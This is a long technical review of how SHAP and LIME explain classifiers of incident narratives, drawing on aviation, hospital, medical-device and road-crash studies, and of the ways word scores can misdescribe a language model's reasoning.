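Averaging a word's scores over all reports mixes how strongly the word affects the classification with how often it occurs. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports contain "smoke", which scores 0.45 each time, and 950 contain "aircraft", which scores only 0.02. The averages are 0.018 for "smoke" and 0.019 for "aircraft", so "aircraft" ranks higher. In the demonstration, the word "a" also ranks high partly because it is so common. The demonstration then charts the largest score that each word reaches in any one report. This would put "smoke" far ahead, but a single unusual report can push a word to the top. The choice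 between the two measures matters a great deal for rare hazards, because a word that determines the classification of every report in a small category may have a very low average over all reports.

A chart of average absolute scores doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the classifier's output, or how its effect varied with context. The word "smoke" scores +0.70 in "smoke in cabin" and +0.45 in "no smoke in cabin". A chart built from these two reports shows a single bar of 0.575 for "smoke", so the manager can't tell from it how the classifier handles negation. When SHAP combines reports, it also divides the score of any block of text it scored as a whole equally among the block's tokens. Each of the 82 tokens in the film review therefore contributes about 0.016, whether or not it influenced the model.

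Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain the whole model by selecting a few reports rather than averaging scores. The explanations of these reports together cover the words that matter most across the data, with as little repetition as possible. By default, the released code draws 1,000 examples and shows five. The explanations keep the sign of each word's score and the surrounding text, so a manager could notice "smoke" next to "no" and check what the classifier did with it. But the classifier sorts thousands of reports every month, so five could easily miss a shortcut that affects only one airline's reports.

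## What happened when SHAP and LIME were applied to incident reports

Researchers have applied SHAP and LIME to aviation safety data several times, but the models they explained used coded fields, weather readings or flight recordings as input instead of narratives. The closest evidence on incident text comes from hospital and medical device reports. Researchers explained transformer-based classifiers of these reports and compared the highlighted words with the classifiers' mistakes.

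### Australian occurrences without their narratives

Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia*, trained four models to sort 26,262 ATSB records from 2003 to 2023 into accidents, serious incidents and incidents. They deleted the Summary field, which contained a narrative of each event, as irrelevant to the classification, along with the reference number, the time and the named location. The models used the remaining fields, such as latitude, longitude, state, fuel type, registration type and type of activity. SHAP could therefore rank those fields but could not score the words in the narratives.

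Incidents made up almost 80% of the records and serious incidents only 7.5%. All four models trained on these data had a recall of 0.00 for serious incidents. The neural network also had a recall of 0.00 for accidents and 1.00 for incidents, so its accuracy of 73.9% was no better than predicting "incident" for every record. Incidents were a smaller share of the test data, probably because the team removed records with missing values. SHAP still produced a ranking for this network, with latitude first, then longitude, activity subtype and state. SHAP ranks inputs by how much they move the model's output, even if they barely move it, so a clear ranking is no evidence that a model has learned anything useful.

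The team used variational autoencoders, neural networks that generate new records resembling their training data, to give the models more examples of the two smaller classes. They added 16,000 synthetic accidents and 17,000 synthetic serious incidents. The models' accuracy then rose to between 95.0% and 99.9%. The random forest improved from 74.4% to 99.9% using the same fields, although each of its trees was limited to two successive splits of the data.

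An improvement that large needs checking, because a model could do well by learning to recognise synthetic records. These now made up 82% of the accidents and 90% of the serious incidents, but none of the incidents. The results by class are consistent with this, because logistic regression identified incidents almost perfectly but mixed up some accidents and serious incidents, the two classes with synthetic data.

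Nanyonga and colleagues write that they tested on real records only. If so, the models can't have relied on this shortcut, because it would have failed on real accidents. But they also describe splitting the balanced dataset at random into training and test sets, which would have put synthetic records in both. The reported accuracies don't resolve the contradiction. Logistic regression's recalls for the three classes average about its reported accuracy of 95.0% only if the classes are similar in size, as in the balanced data, while the support vector machine's accuracy of 98.7% fits the original class proportions better.

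The same doubt applies to the explanations. Longitude ranked first for all four models trained on the balanced data, and latitude was in the top four for each. The team regards coordinates as relevant features that match expert expectations, but describes no consultation with experts. Coordinates might indicate the kind of flying, since airline traffic concentrates around large cities and crop spraying does not. Alternatively, real incidents might share the exact coordinates of a few airports, while the autoencoder scattered its synthetic accidents between them. Longitude would rank high in the SHAP chart in either case. Telling the two apart would require testing the models on real records that were not used to train them or the autoencoders.

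### Weather readings, flight data and a planned study of FAA reports

Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management*, had used the ATSB's occurrence database four years earlier, but only for the outcome their model predicted, which was whether an incident or accident occurred. The inputs were the month and the day's weather, including rainfall, gusts, and cloud, wind and pressure at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. Their model was XGBoost, which adds up the results of many decision trees, and they explained its predictions with both SHAP and LIME. They found that LIME's results were not stable enough and that SHAP was slow to compute.

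They also sketched an interface with three modes. It stays silent while the predicted risk is below a safety threshold, prompts the user when the risk rises above it, and shows details on request. The interface is meant for live operations, where a warning that names the wind or the cloud could be useful. An analyst coding a report after the event instead needs to know whether the classifier interpreted the pilot's account correctly.

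SHAP and LIME are also common in research on recorded flight data, where researchers use them to find the factors behind safety events during landing, according to *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026). Related methods highlight stretches of a recording, but experts still have to turn the highlights into a causal account. In a narrative report, the pilot has already written an account, so the analyst instead needs to know whether the classifier used the right part of it.

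*Understanding Aviation Mental Health with Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Incident Reports*, an abstract by Cankaya from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed using text mining, SHAP and LIME to find traces of mental health problems in FAA reports, but the project has no results. The conference accepted the poster, but Cankaya was unable to attend to present it. The topic would be a hard test for any explanation method. Cankaya describes mental health as taboo among aviation professionals and hidden in their reports, so people labeling the reports would often have to guess, and SHAP would then show which words the model associates with those guesses.

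### Transformers that read aviation narratives, without SHAP or LIME

Searches in late 2026 found no study that used SHAP or LIME to explain how a transformer classified ASRS or NTSB narratives, and no test of such explanations with aviation safety analysts. The searches were not exhaustive, and an airline could have done either without publishing it.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) describes recent work that combined BERT with topic modelling to identify pilot failures in NTSB accident reports. *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) used other deep learning models to infer the phase of flight from NTSB narratives, and calls for research on explanations, which it says would foster trust. In Australia, narrative classification and SHAP have been applied to ATSB data in separate studies. Researchers at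 the University of New South Wales ran BERT on ATSB narratives in *Deep Learning Approaches for Classifying Aviation Safety Incidents* and left interpretability to future work, while their colleagues ran SHAP on ATSB records after removing the narratives.

In *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management*, Jonk, de Vries and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to assign 12 human-factors labels, such as Confusion and Fatigue, to ASRS narratives. The model predicted exactly the right set of labels for only 20% of 5,937 test reports, a problem that word scores might help with. A similar model for Canadian reports was exactly right 70% of the time, even though it had 27 categories to choose from.

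The ASRS reports carry more labels each, which makes an exact match harder. Scarce examples explain only a little of the gap, because leaving out labels with 1,000 examples or fewer raised the figure to only about 30%. Jonk and colleagues suspect that coders often disagreed about the ASRS labels, but they inferred this from the scores, and it is impossible to tell from a low score which labels are wrong. If BERT predicts Fatigue for a report without that label and LIME highlights "tired", an analyst can read the surrounding sentence to decide whether the coder or the model made the mistake. Researchers have tried this on medical device reports, and others have measured how often the highlighted words reveal an error in hospital reports. Both are indirect evidence for aviation, but the reports are similar in form, with a free-text account next to coded fields.

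### Hospital reports: irrelevant words as an error alarm

*A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 861 safety reports from the maternity units of one US hospital, filed in 2019 and 2020. Staff at such hospitals choose an event type when they file a report, and a patient safety analyst then checks it. The team kept only reports of the seven most common of 25 event types, which left 627, and set aside 126 of these for testing.

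The study's best classifier used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to turn each report into a vector and a support vector machine to choose the event type. It classified 95 of the 126 test reports correctly. The best model based on word counts, a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, classified 84 correctly. A hospital that chose the RoBERTa classifier would gain 11 correct classifications in 126 reports but give up a model that people can read directly.

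LIME's explanations of the RoBERTa classifier varied widely in quality. The classifier correctly labelled a report about wrong medication doses as medication, and LIME highlighted "ketorolac", "ibuprofen" and "doses". The classifier also correctly labelled another report as equipment, but the highlighted words were "our", "handle" and "or". It mislabelled a third report, about equipment, as medication, and the highlighted words were "pitocin", "pump", "available" and "use". Across the whole dataset, the words that were most often influential for the assessment and diagnosis category included "was" and "till".

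Chen and colleagues then asked two graduate students in human factors to judge, for every test report, whether any highlighted word was relevant to the predicted event type. The students worked independently and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifier was right far more often when at least one highlighted word was relevant.

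| Highlighted words | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant | 78 | 15 | 93 |
| None relevant | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| All test reports | 95 | 31 | 126 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reports with irrelevant highlights need extra scrutiny. This rule flags 33 reports, which contain 16 of the 31 errors. Thirty-three reports picked at random would contain about eight, so the rule roughly doubles the number of errors an analyst finds by rereading that many. Correcting all 16 would raise accuracy from 75% to 88%. Because the sample contains so few errors, the share of errors the rule catches is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 68%.

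The alarm justifies rereading a report but is a poor reason to reject its label. An analyst who overruled all 33 flagged predictions would remove 16 wrong labels but also 17 correct ones.

The pitocin report shows how errors can get past the alarm. Pitocin is a drug for inducing labour, so the word is relevant to medication, but the report belonged under equipment. A narrative often contains words that fit several categories, and a wrong prediction can rest on words that fit the wrong category. In aviation, a classifier might put a mechanic's report of a fatigue crack under Physical Factors, the category that includes tiredness, with "fatigue" highlighted. By the students' standard, the word would count as relevant and would not trigger the alarm.

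That standard was lenient, because a single relevant word was enough to pass. A stricter rule, such as requiring most of the highlighted words to be relevant, would flag more reports and might catch more errors, but it would also require more rereading. The result also depends on who judges relevance. The team's list of influential words for the supplies category includes "OR" in capitals, which presumably means operating room. If the "or" in the equipment example meant the same, that explanation was more sensible than it looked. A nurse would probably have noticed this sooner than a human-factors student, just as a pilot would know that "RA" in an incident narrative can mean a resolution advisory, which is an instruction for avoiding a collision.

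Analysts could use two simpler aids instead of the alarm. The first is the classifier's own probability. An analyst could reread the 33 reports with the lowest probabilities without computing any explanation. Chen and colleagues don't report how this compares with the alarm, so LIME may add little to the probability. The second aid is a display of the two most probable event types. For 12 of the 31 errors, the second most probable type was correct, so the analyst would see the right answer, which a highlighted word does not provide.

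Checking a few highlighted words saves an analyst time only if it is quicker than reading the report. It may not be quicker for a hospital report of a few sentences. It could save more time on a 400-word ASRS narrative, but a longer text also contains more words that could look relevant by accident.

### Device reports: four false positives

Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, used LIME to examine a classifier's individual mistakes. Their data came from MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports. They trained ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to medical notes, to recognise events involving health information technology, such as software faults, using roughly equal numbers of reports with and without such events. On 741 test reports, the model found every health information technology event and produced only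 four false positives, judged against experts' labels. The team applied LIME to these four reports and read their texts.

- In the first, "handpiece" was mainly responsible. The classifier had learned during training to associate the word with information technology, so this was a misleading cue.
- In the second, the main words were "images" and "system". The report described a communication error that mixed up images, which is an information technology event. The experts' label was wrong.
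- In the third, "machine", "images" and "ultrasound" stood out. A system had frozen while acquiring images, and again the label was wrong.
- In the fourth, the classifier relied on "numbers", "34" and "various" in a report about a medication cassette reservoir. These words have nothing to do with the category.

The classifier was right in two of its four apparent errors, and the other two could be repaired in different ways. An engineer could look for the source of the "handpiece" association in the training data and add counterexamples. Luschi and colleagues suggest further training for the fourth case, so that the model learns to interpret "numbers" and "various" in context.

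LIME was only partly responsible for finding the label errors. The four reports stood out because the model's predictions differed from their labels, and the team identified the mistakes by reading them. Someone who read the same four reports without highlighting would probably have found both errors. LIME directed attention to certain words, which saves little time on four short reports but could save more on 400 long ones. LIME is harder to replace in the first case, because a reader can't tell from the text alone that "handpiece" misled the model.

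The two wrong labels matter beyond this test because the reports labelled as outside the category were a random sample from a pool of about 490,000. About 370 of them were in the test set. If reports throughout the pool were mislabelled at the same rate, it would contain some 2,600 unrecognised information technology events, more than the 1,857 that the experts had found. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they illustrate a danger for any rare hazard, including those in aviation. When nearly all reports belong to other categories, a coding error rate of half a percent can leave as many cases unrecognised as the coders found.

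Examining only false positives also misses cases where an irrelevant word leads the classifier to the correct answer. If "handpiece" did this in other reports, nobody had a reason to look at them. The hospital study found 17 correct predictions with no relevant words because the students went through every test report, including those classified correctly. A safety office that inspects only disagreements would miss such shortcuts until the data changed and they began to cause errors.

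Luschi and colleagues also combined each method's scores over the whole test set. Both methods associated words such as "handheld" with information technology, but for the other class, SHAP listed ordinary words ("device", "product", "reported"), while LIME listed rarer ones ("fowler", "bilirubin", "bladder"). The team attributes this difference mainly to how it combined the scores. The LIME chart, unlike the SHAP one, averaged each word's score only over the times the word appeared, so rare words could rank high.

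### Road crashes: SHAP on narratives and on coded records

Road safety research comes closest in method to the missing aviation study. According to *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025), Jaradat and colleagues used SHAP with a BERT-based classifier to identify the words in crash narratives that most influenced its severity predictions. The paper's review of the field also warns that researchers have yet to ensure that such explanations are faithful to the model's decision process.

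*RaX-Crash* (2025) tries to validate SHAP by comparing it with another explanation. It uses an XGBoost model that predicts injury severity from coded crash records. For each crash, the researchers took the three features with the largest SHAP scores and checked whether a small language model mentioned them in its own written explanation. Their alignment score combines the share of SHAP's top three that the language model mentioned with the share of the factors it mentioned that were in the top three. LLaMA 3.2 scored 0.61 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.55, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to emphasise the same dominant factors.

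The scores show considerable disagreement, and even perfect agreement would prove little. The shared factors were pedestrian involvement, darkness and a lack of safety equipment. Anyone who knows about road accidents would name these without looking at the XGBoost model, and a language model's training data includes a great deal about road accidents. This kind of agreement measures how plausible the SHAP ranking is.

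In *CrashSage*, Zhen and Yang (2025) turned coded crash records from Washington State into written descriptions so that a language model, LLaMA3-8B, could predict severity from text. They scored the input words with a gradient-based method, which uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each word matters. They argue that SHAP on coded fields misses the sequence of events and other context. But their descriptions were generated from database fields, so they cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Aviation analysts who see highlighted words should therefore check whether a pilot wrote them or a program generated them from coded fields.

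### Inspection by researchers and trust among users

The hospital and device studies show that word scores can help people inspect a classifier. The scores helped researchers and students find a misleading cue and some predictions based on irrelevant words, and review the labels. These people had time to examine reports one by one and knew which predictions disagreed with the labels. An analyst screening new reports has no labels to compare with, so the two mislabelled device reports and the "handpiece" report would at first look the same, as predictions with a few highlighted words.

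None of these studies measured trust, although several draw conclusions about it. Nanyonga and colleagues call SHAP's insights into the Australian models essential to building stakeholders' trust, but no stakeholders took part. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations foster trust in classifiers. They designed an interface that shows a reporter the two most probable event types with their probabilities and highlights the influential words in green. When they published the design in January 2024, they acknowledged that they had not tested it with users, warned that the interface might bias decisions, and planned a usability study with health professionals.

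In their results, the highlights were relevant for 78 correct predictions and 15 wrong ones, and irrelevant for 17 correct predictions and 16 wrong ones. Relevant highlights may make people more willing to accept a prediction, whether or not it is correct, and irrelevant ones may make them doubt it. Whether users end up with more correct labels depends on how they react to each group, which only experiments on people's decisions can establish.

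The interface also asks reporters whether they agree with the classifier, and the hospital could use their answers to refine it. If the green highlighting persuades a reporter to accept a wrong event type, the hospital could then train the classifier on its own error, which the reporter had marked as correct.

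## Where word scores misdescribe a language model

When LIME highlighted a word, such as "handpiece", the researchers in the hospital and device studies concluded that the classifier had relied on it. But a word's score also depends on how LIME or SHAP alters the text, which other words the report contains and how the classifier splits the text into tokens. Most measurements of these effects come from news articles, film reviews, artificial text and tables of data, so they are indirect evidence about incident reports.

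### Broken sentences

A classifier learns from complete reports, but LIME and SHAP run it on copies with words missing. Its training doesn't determine how it should classify a fragment such as "captain the after was", so the scores partly reflect how it handles broken sentences.

In an invented example, mechanics leave words out of their notes, so a classifier has learned to treat missing words as a sign of the category Maintenance. It gives "the captain felt tired" a Maintenance probability of 0.10. Removing any word or words raises the probability to 0.40. Because the four words have identical effects, SHAP divides the −0.30 difference equally and scores each at −0.075. An analyst would read "captain" and "tired" as mild evidence against Maintenance, but the classifier responded only to whether the sentence was complete.

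BERT can handle an occasional mask because it was originally trained to predict hidden words. But that training hid only a small share of each text, while LIME removes about half of the report's distinct words from the average copy.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, consider this wrong in principle. They define an explanation as valid only if it rests on data like the classifier's training data. LIME breaks this rule by generating its copies at random, and the common versions of SHAP break it by combining part of one record with parts of others. Li and Ting concede that LIME and SHAP serve a different aim, understanding the model over all possible inputs, but they see little practical use for it. They do not measure how much broken sentences distort the explanations of a language model.

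One remedy is to follow Lundberg and Lee's original definition and average the output over real reports that contain the remaining words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the conditional value:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

The alternative, the marginal value, fills in the removed words without regard to the words that remain. The two values are equal only if the features are independent, and the words in a text depend on one another.

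The conditional value avoids broken sentences, but it can give credit to words that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for any report that contains "separation" and 0.1 for any other. "Separation" appears in one in ten of all reports, but in nine in ten of those that contain "loss". The average output is then 0.18 over all reports and 0.82 over those with "loss". For a report with both words, the conditional Shapley values are +0.40 for "separation" and +0.32 for "loss". Deleting words instead would give "loss" its correct score of zero.

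### Synonyms and other redundant cues

A tired pilot is likely to mention being tired more than once. Suppose a classifier raises the probability of Duty Cycle from 0.1 to 0.9 if a report contains "tired", "exhausted" or both. In a report with both, deleting either word leaves the output at 0.9, so a test that deletes one word at a time gives each a score of zero. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the words can be added. The first word adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a score of 0.4.

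A different classifier might add 0.4 for each word separately. SHAP would give the same two scores, but deleting "tired" would now lower the output to 0.5. An analyst can't tell from the chart which classifier produced the scores, and so can't tell how much the output depends on "tired".

Redundant words can also push a shortcut to the top of the list. In another invented report, any one of four fatigue words is enough to add 0.6 to a base of 0.1, and an airport code adds 0.2. The fatigue words share their 0.6, so each scores 0.15, and the airport code comes first with 0.20. Deleting words one at a time is even more misleading, because the fatigue words all score zero. Scoring related words as a group fixes this, giving the fatigue words 0.6 and the airport code 0.2. But someone has to choose the groups, and a related word they leave out will hide the effect of the rest.

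Redundant words also make it uncertain what a classifier learns. If "tired" and "fatigued" nearly always occur together in the training reports, a model can do equally well by relying on either, and random choices during training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to every model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning it orders every pair. If one model relies more on "tired" and the retrained model relies more on "fatigued", a ranking that puts the two words in the same order for both models must be wrong about one of them.

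Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP scores, and reporting a tie when neither of two features is clearly ahead. This cuts ranking reversals to below 1%. Their theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, so it applies more directly to a manager's chart than to the explanation of one report.

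The average also describes 25 models, while a safety office runs only one. A researcher studying fatigue may well prefer the average, but a manager would want to know if the installed classifier ignores "fatigued", which the average would not show.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

If a method tends to highlight the last sentence of any text, analysts can learn little about the classifier from its highlights. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such biases by training models on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One set mixed "table", "the" and full stops, a second contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained orderings of punctuation marks.

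For each set, Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and the newer, related ModernBERT ten times with different random seeds, using 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. They then recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked first. Over many texts, an unbiased method should pick every position and every kind of token about equally often. They measured each method's distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges below cover the three sets.

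| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (partition) | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.26 | 0.02–0.19 | 0.03–0.22 |
| LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.03–0.23 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 | 0.04–0.34 | 0.01–0.56 |

The vanilla gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's vector, was the most erratic. SHAP and LIME did better but were still biased. Averaged over all six methods, ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's on two of the three sets and the same on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

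These distances reflect the model's bias as well as the explanation method's, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge. A network trained on random labels may still respond to the first token, and an explanation that highlighted that token would then be faithful. Only the differences between methods that explain the same model must come from the methods.

Their second experiment used real English. They joined three sentences that all stated a cause, or three that did not, in all six possible orders. BERT and ModernBERT learned to distinguish the two kinds of text almost perfectly, with F1 above 0.98. If position made no difference, the top-ranked word would fall equally often in the first, second and third sentences. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last, especially in texts without causes. For ModernBERT on texts with causes, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with SHAP and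 0.01 with LIME.

For BERT, LIME mostly picked sensible verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". In texts without causes, the methods more often picked punctuation and words like "the", since there was no cue to find. An analyst who asks why a report did *not* get a fatigue label may likewise be shown punctuation and common words.

An explanation method's bias towards the end of a text could be hard to notice in aviation reports. A pilot might describe an altitude deviation and close with "I think we were all tired". A method that favours last sentences would highlight "tired" even if the classifier had relied on something in the first paragraph, and the explanation would look convincing. A safety office could check by moving that sentence to the beginning. If the classifier's output stays the same but the highlight moves to the new last sentence, the highlight depends on position.

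Another check is to explain a second category for the same report. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) did this with methods based on a transformer's attention and found that three of them ranked the tokens almost identically whichever class they were explaining, so the rankings revealed little about why the model chose a particular class. With SHAP, the check is useful only when there are at least three categories, because with two, the scores for one are the scores for the other with the signs reversed.

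### Rankings that change from run to run

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same report give slightly different scores. If a word is present in half of $n$ copies, the random error in its score is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in the classifier's output that the other words leave unexplained. Take a spread of 0.2 and two words whose true scores are 0.06 and 0.04. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, they would appear in the wrong order in fewer than 1% of runs. A team with a slow transformer might cut the number to 200, and the order would then be wrong in about 31% of runs. LIME's unequal weights increase the error further. The top word in a chart is usually secure, but the words in the middle may well change places.

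Evidence is mixed on how much LIME's scores vary with the random seed. In the experiment with causal sentences, LIME was the most consistent of the six methods across seeds. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that when LIME scored short slices of audio separately, its agreement across seeds was barely better than that of shuffled scores. Most combinations of method and input in that study had agreement below 0.6. The experiment with causal sentences recorded only which of three sentences contained the top word, and that is much easier to reproduce than a ranking of many small slices. A chart of word scores for a 400-word narrative is harder to reproduce than the first and easier than the second.

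Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same chart every time, but the order of two words may still be due to chance. Running LIME with several different seeds and ranking only the words that keep their order is more informative. SHAP's partition method doesn't sample at random, so it avoids this problem.

Small changes in wording can still alter a partition explanation. In the earlier "loss of separation" example, "separation" got half the credit because the method's tree grouped "loss" with "of". If the pilot adds one word near the beginning and the tree groups "of" with "separation" instead, "loss" gets half the credit, even though the classifier's response is the same in both versions.

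Rewording a report can change what the classifier does, so a change in the scores is not always a fault in the explanation. An analyst should first check whether the classifier's output changed. It is unknown how often minor rewording changes the ranking of the highlighted words in incident narratives. Lin, Covert and Lee report in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that research on this kind of sensitivity has concentrated on gradient-based methods and has paid less attention to methods that remove features, such as LIME and SHAP.

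### Different methods, different explanations

Suppose LIME ranks the words of a fatigue report as "tired", "rest", "duty", "hours", "captain", and SHAP ranks them as "rest", "tired", "duty", "food", "hours". Four of the five words are on both lists, so the *feature agreement* is 0.8. Only "duty" is in the same position on both, so the *rank agreement* is 0.2.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Their paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, then defined these measures. They next trained an LSTM to sort news texts by topic and explained its predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They compared the top 11 words in each explanation, a quarter of the words in the average text.

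Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random orderings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so the methods had a little in common. The measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves all the others down. A correlation over the full rankings is less strict. On that scale, where 1 means identical order, LIME scored 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods and KernelSHAP scored 0.2 to 0.4.

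Random sampling explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either drew copies until adding more made no significant difference or used far more than earlier work recommended. The number of pieces the input is divided into seems to matter more. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Scoring whole phrases or sentences of a narrative might therefore produce more agreement than scoring words, but it would give less detail.

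Newer results are mixed on how well these methods agree with each other. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), LIME and a gradient-based method each ranked a language model's written explanations of its answers, and their top choices matched in only about 20% of 10,880 examples. But *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that SHAP correlated moderately with two gradient-based methods, which correlated strongly with each other. Correlations among the three ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. These methods scored 116 internal features of a sentiment classifier rather than the words in its input. On credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

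Krishna and colleagues also asked roughly two dozen practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would use. In 86% of responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually badly posed, because each method defines importance differently. An office can still decide what it wants to know, such as whether deleting one word would change the category, and choose the method that measures it.

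A method whose scores differ from those of all the others is somewhat suspect. In the experiments on random tokens, the method that differed most from the rest had the most position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the most bias towards particular tokens in four of the six. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that their scores are right, because LIME and SHAP both use texts with missing words and can share the same errors.

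*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This adds a second training objective besides accuracy, and two explanations that agree can still both be wrong. A developer can also build a model so that its explanations hide what it uses.

### Split abbreviations and unread endings

If a tokenizer splits an abbreviation, SHAP can give credit to a word that the classifier ignores. In an invented example, the tokenizer splits NOTAM, a notice that warns pilots of hazards or changes at an airport, into "not" and "am". The classifier gives the fatigue category a score of 0.9 if the report contains "tired", but only 0.1 if it also contains "not" as a separate word. NOTAM as a whole has no effect on the score.

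When SHAP hides the "am" in NOTAM and leaves "not", it creates a negation that the pilot never wrote. The Shapley values are +0.67 for "tired", −0.13 for "not" and +0.27 for "am". The display adds the two fragments' scores and gives NOTAM +0.13, although the classifier ignores the word. If SHAP treated NOTAM as one unit, the scores would be +0.80 for "tired" and zero for NOTAM. LIME avoids this error because it deletes whole words. Keeping the fragments of each word together fixes the error in SHAP, and a list of aviation abbreviations would help to find the words worth checking.

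Long reports create a different problem because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the beginning and end of the text. If the tokenizer produced 1.5 tokens per word, a 400-word ASRS narrative would come to 600 tokens. BERT would process the first 340 words, and the software would cut off the other 60. The Little Rock pilot mentioned the 13-hour day only near the end, so a classifier might never process the best evidence for Duty Cycle.

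The explanation can hide this cutoff. When LIME deletes half the words of the 600-token report, the copy has about 300 tokens, so its ending fits within the limit. The classifier reads about the 13-hour day in many of the copies, though not in the report itself. LIME could give "13" a high score, and the analyst would conclude that the classifier had read the passage in the report but that the passage was insufficient. SHAP can produce the same error if it collapses runs of hidden tokens into a single mask. If it keeps one mask per token, the unread words all score zero, as do words that the classifier read but that did not affect its output.

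Cutting the report to the classifier's input limit before making copies would prevent these false scores, and the display could show the omitted text in grey. This would correct the explanation, but the classifier still wouldn't process the ending. To include it, an office could classify a long report in overlapping parts, which requires a rule for combining the results, or use a model with a higher limit, such as ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens.

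### When irrelevant words outrank relevant ones

Some problems lie in the Shapley values themselves, so more copies and better tokenization would not remove them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The paper describes classifiers for which exact Shapley values give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a higher score.

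The following invented classifier has the same structure as an example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). It outputs 0.6 for any report that contains "autopilot". For other reports, it outputs 0.8 if they contain "turbulence" and 0 if they don't. A report with both words gets 0.6, and "autopilot" alone guarantees that output. "Turbulence" is irrelevant by the definition above, because removing it would not change the output.

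| How the method treats missing words | autopilot | turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over all four combinations, equally likely | 0 | +0.10 |
| Deletes them | +0.20 | +0.40 |

Both versions rank the irrelevant word first. "Autopilot" raises the output when it comes first and lowers the output when it comes after "turbulence", so its average effect is small. "Turbulence" gets all its credit from versions of the report without "autopilot", but the pilot's actual report contains that word.

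Huang and Marques-Silva assume that features have two values and that every combination is equally likely. Words that are either present or absent fit the first assumption, but text does not fit the second, because most combinations of words are gibberish. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for functions of any number of two-valued features, and Létoffé and colleagues give examples with continuous inputs and outputs. These results show that misranking is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

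Whether a word is relevant also depends on what counts as the same prediction. The example treats 0.6 and 0.8 as different predictions. If an office flags every report above 0.5, "turbulence" alone is also enough to guarantee a flag, so it is relevant. An analyst who only wants to know why the report was flagged then has less reason to object to the word's score.

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics keep Shapley's formula but fault the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, which is the model's expected output. They replace it with a value that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, "autopilot" would then score 1 and "turbulence" 0.

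Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those from their corrected version on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.41 for one of spam e-mail and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. These figures measure how closely SHAP agrees with the critics' own definition, so only people who accept that definition will find them persuasive. For a language model, nobody can check that a set of words guarantees the prediction in every possible text. The corrected tool checks a sample instead, so someone must again decide which texts to include.

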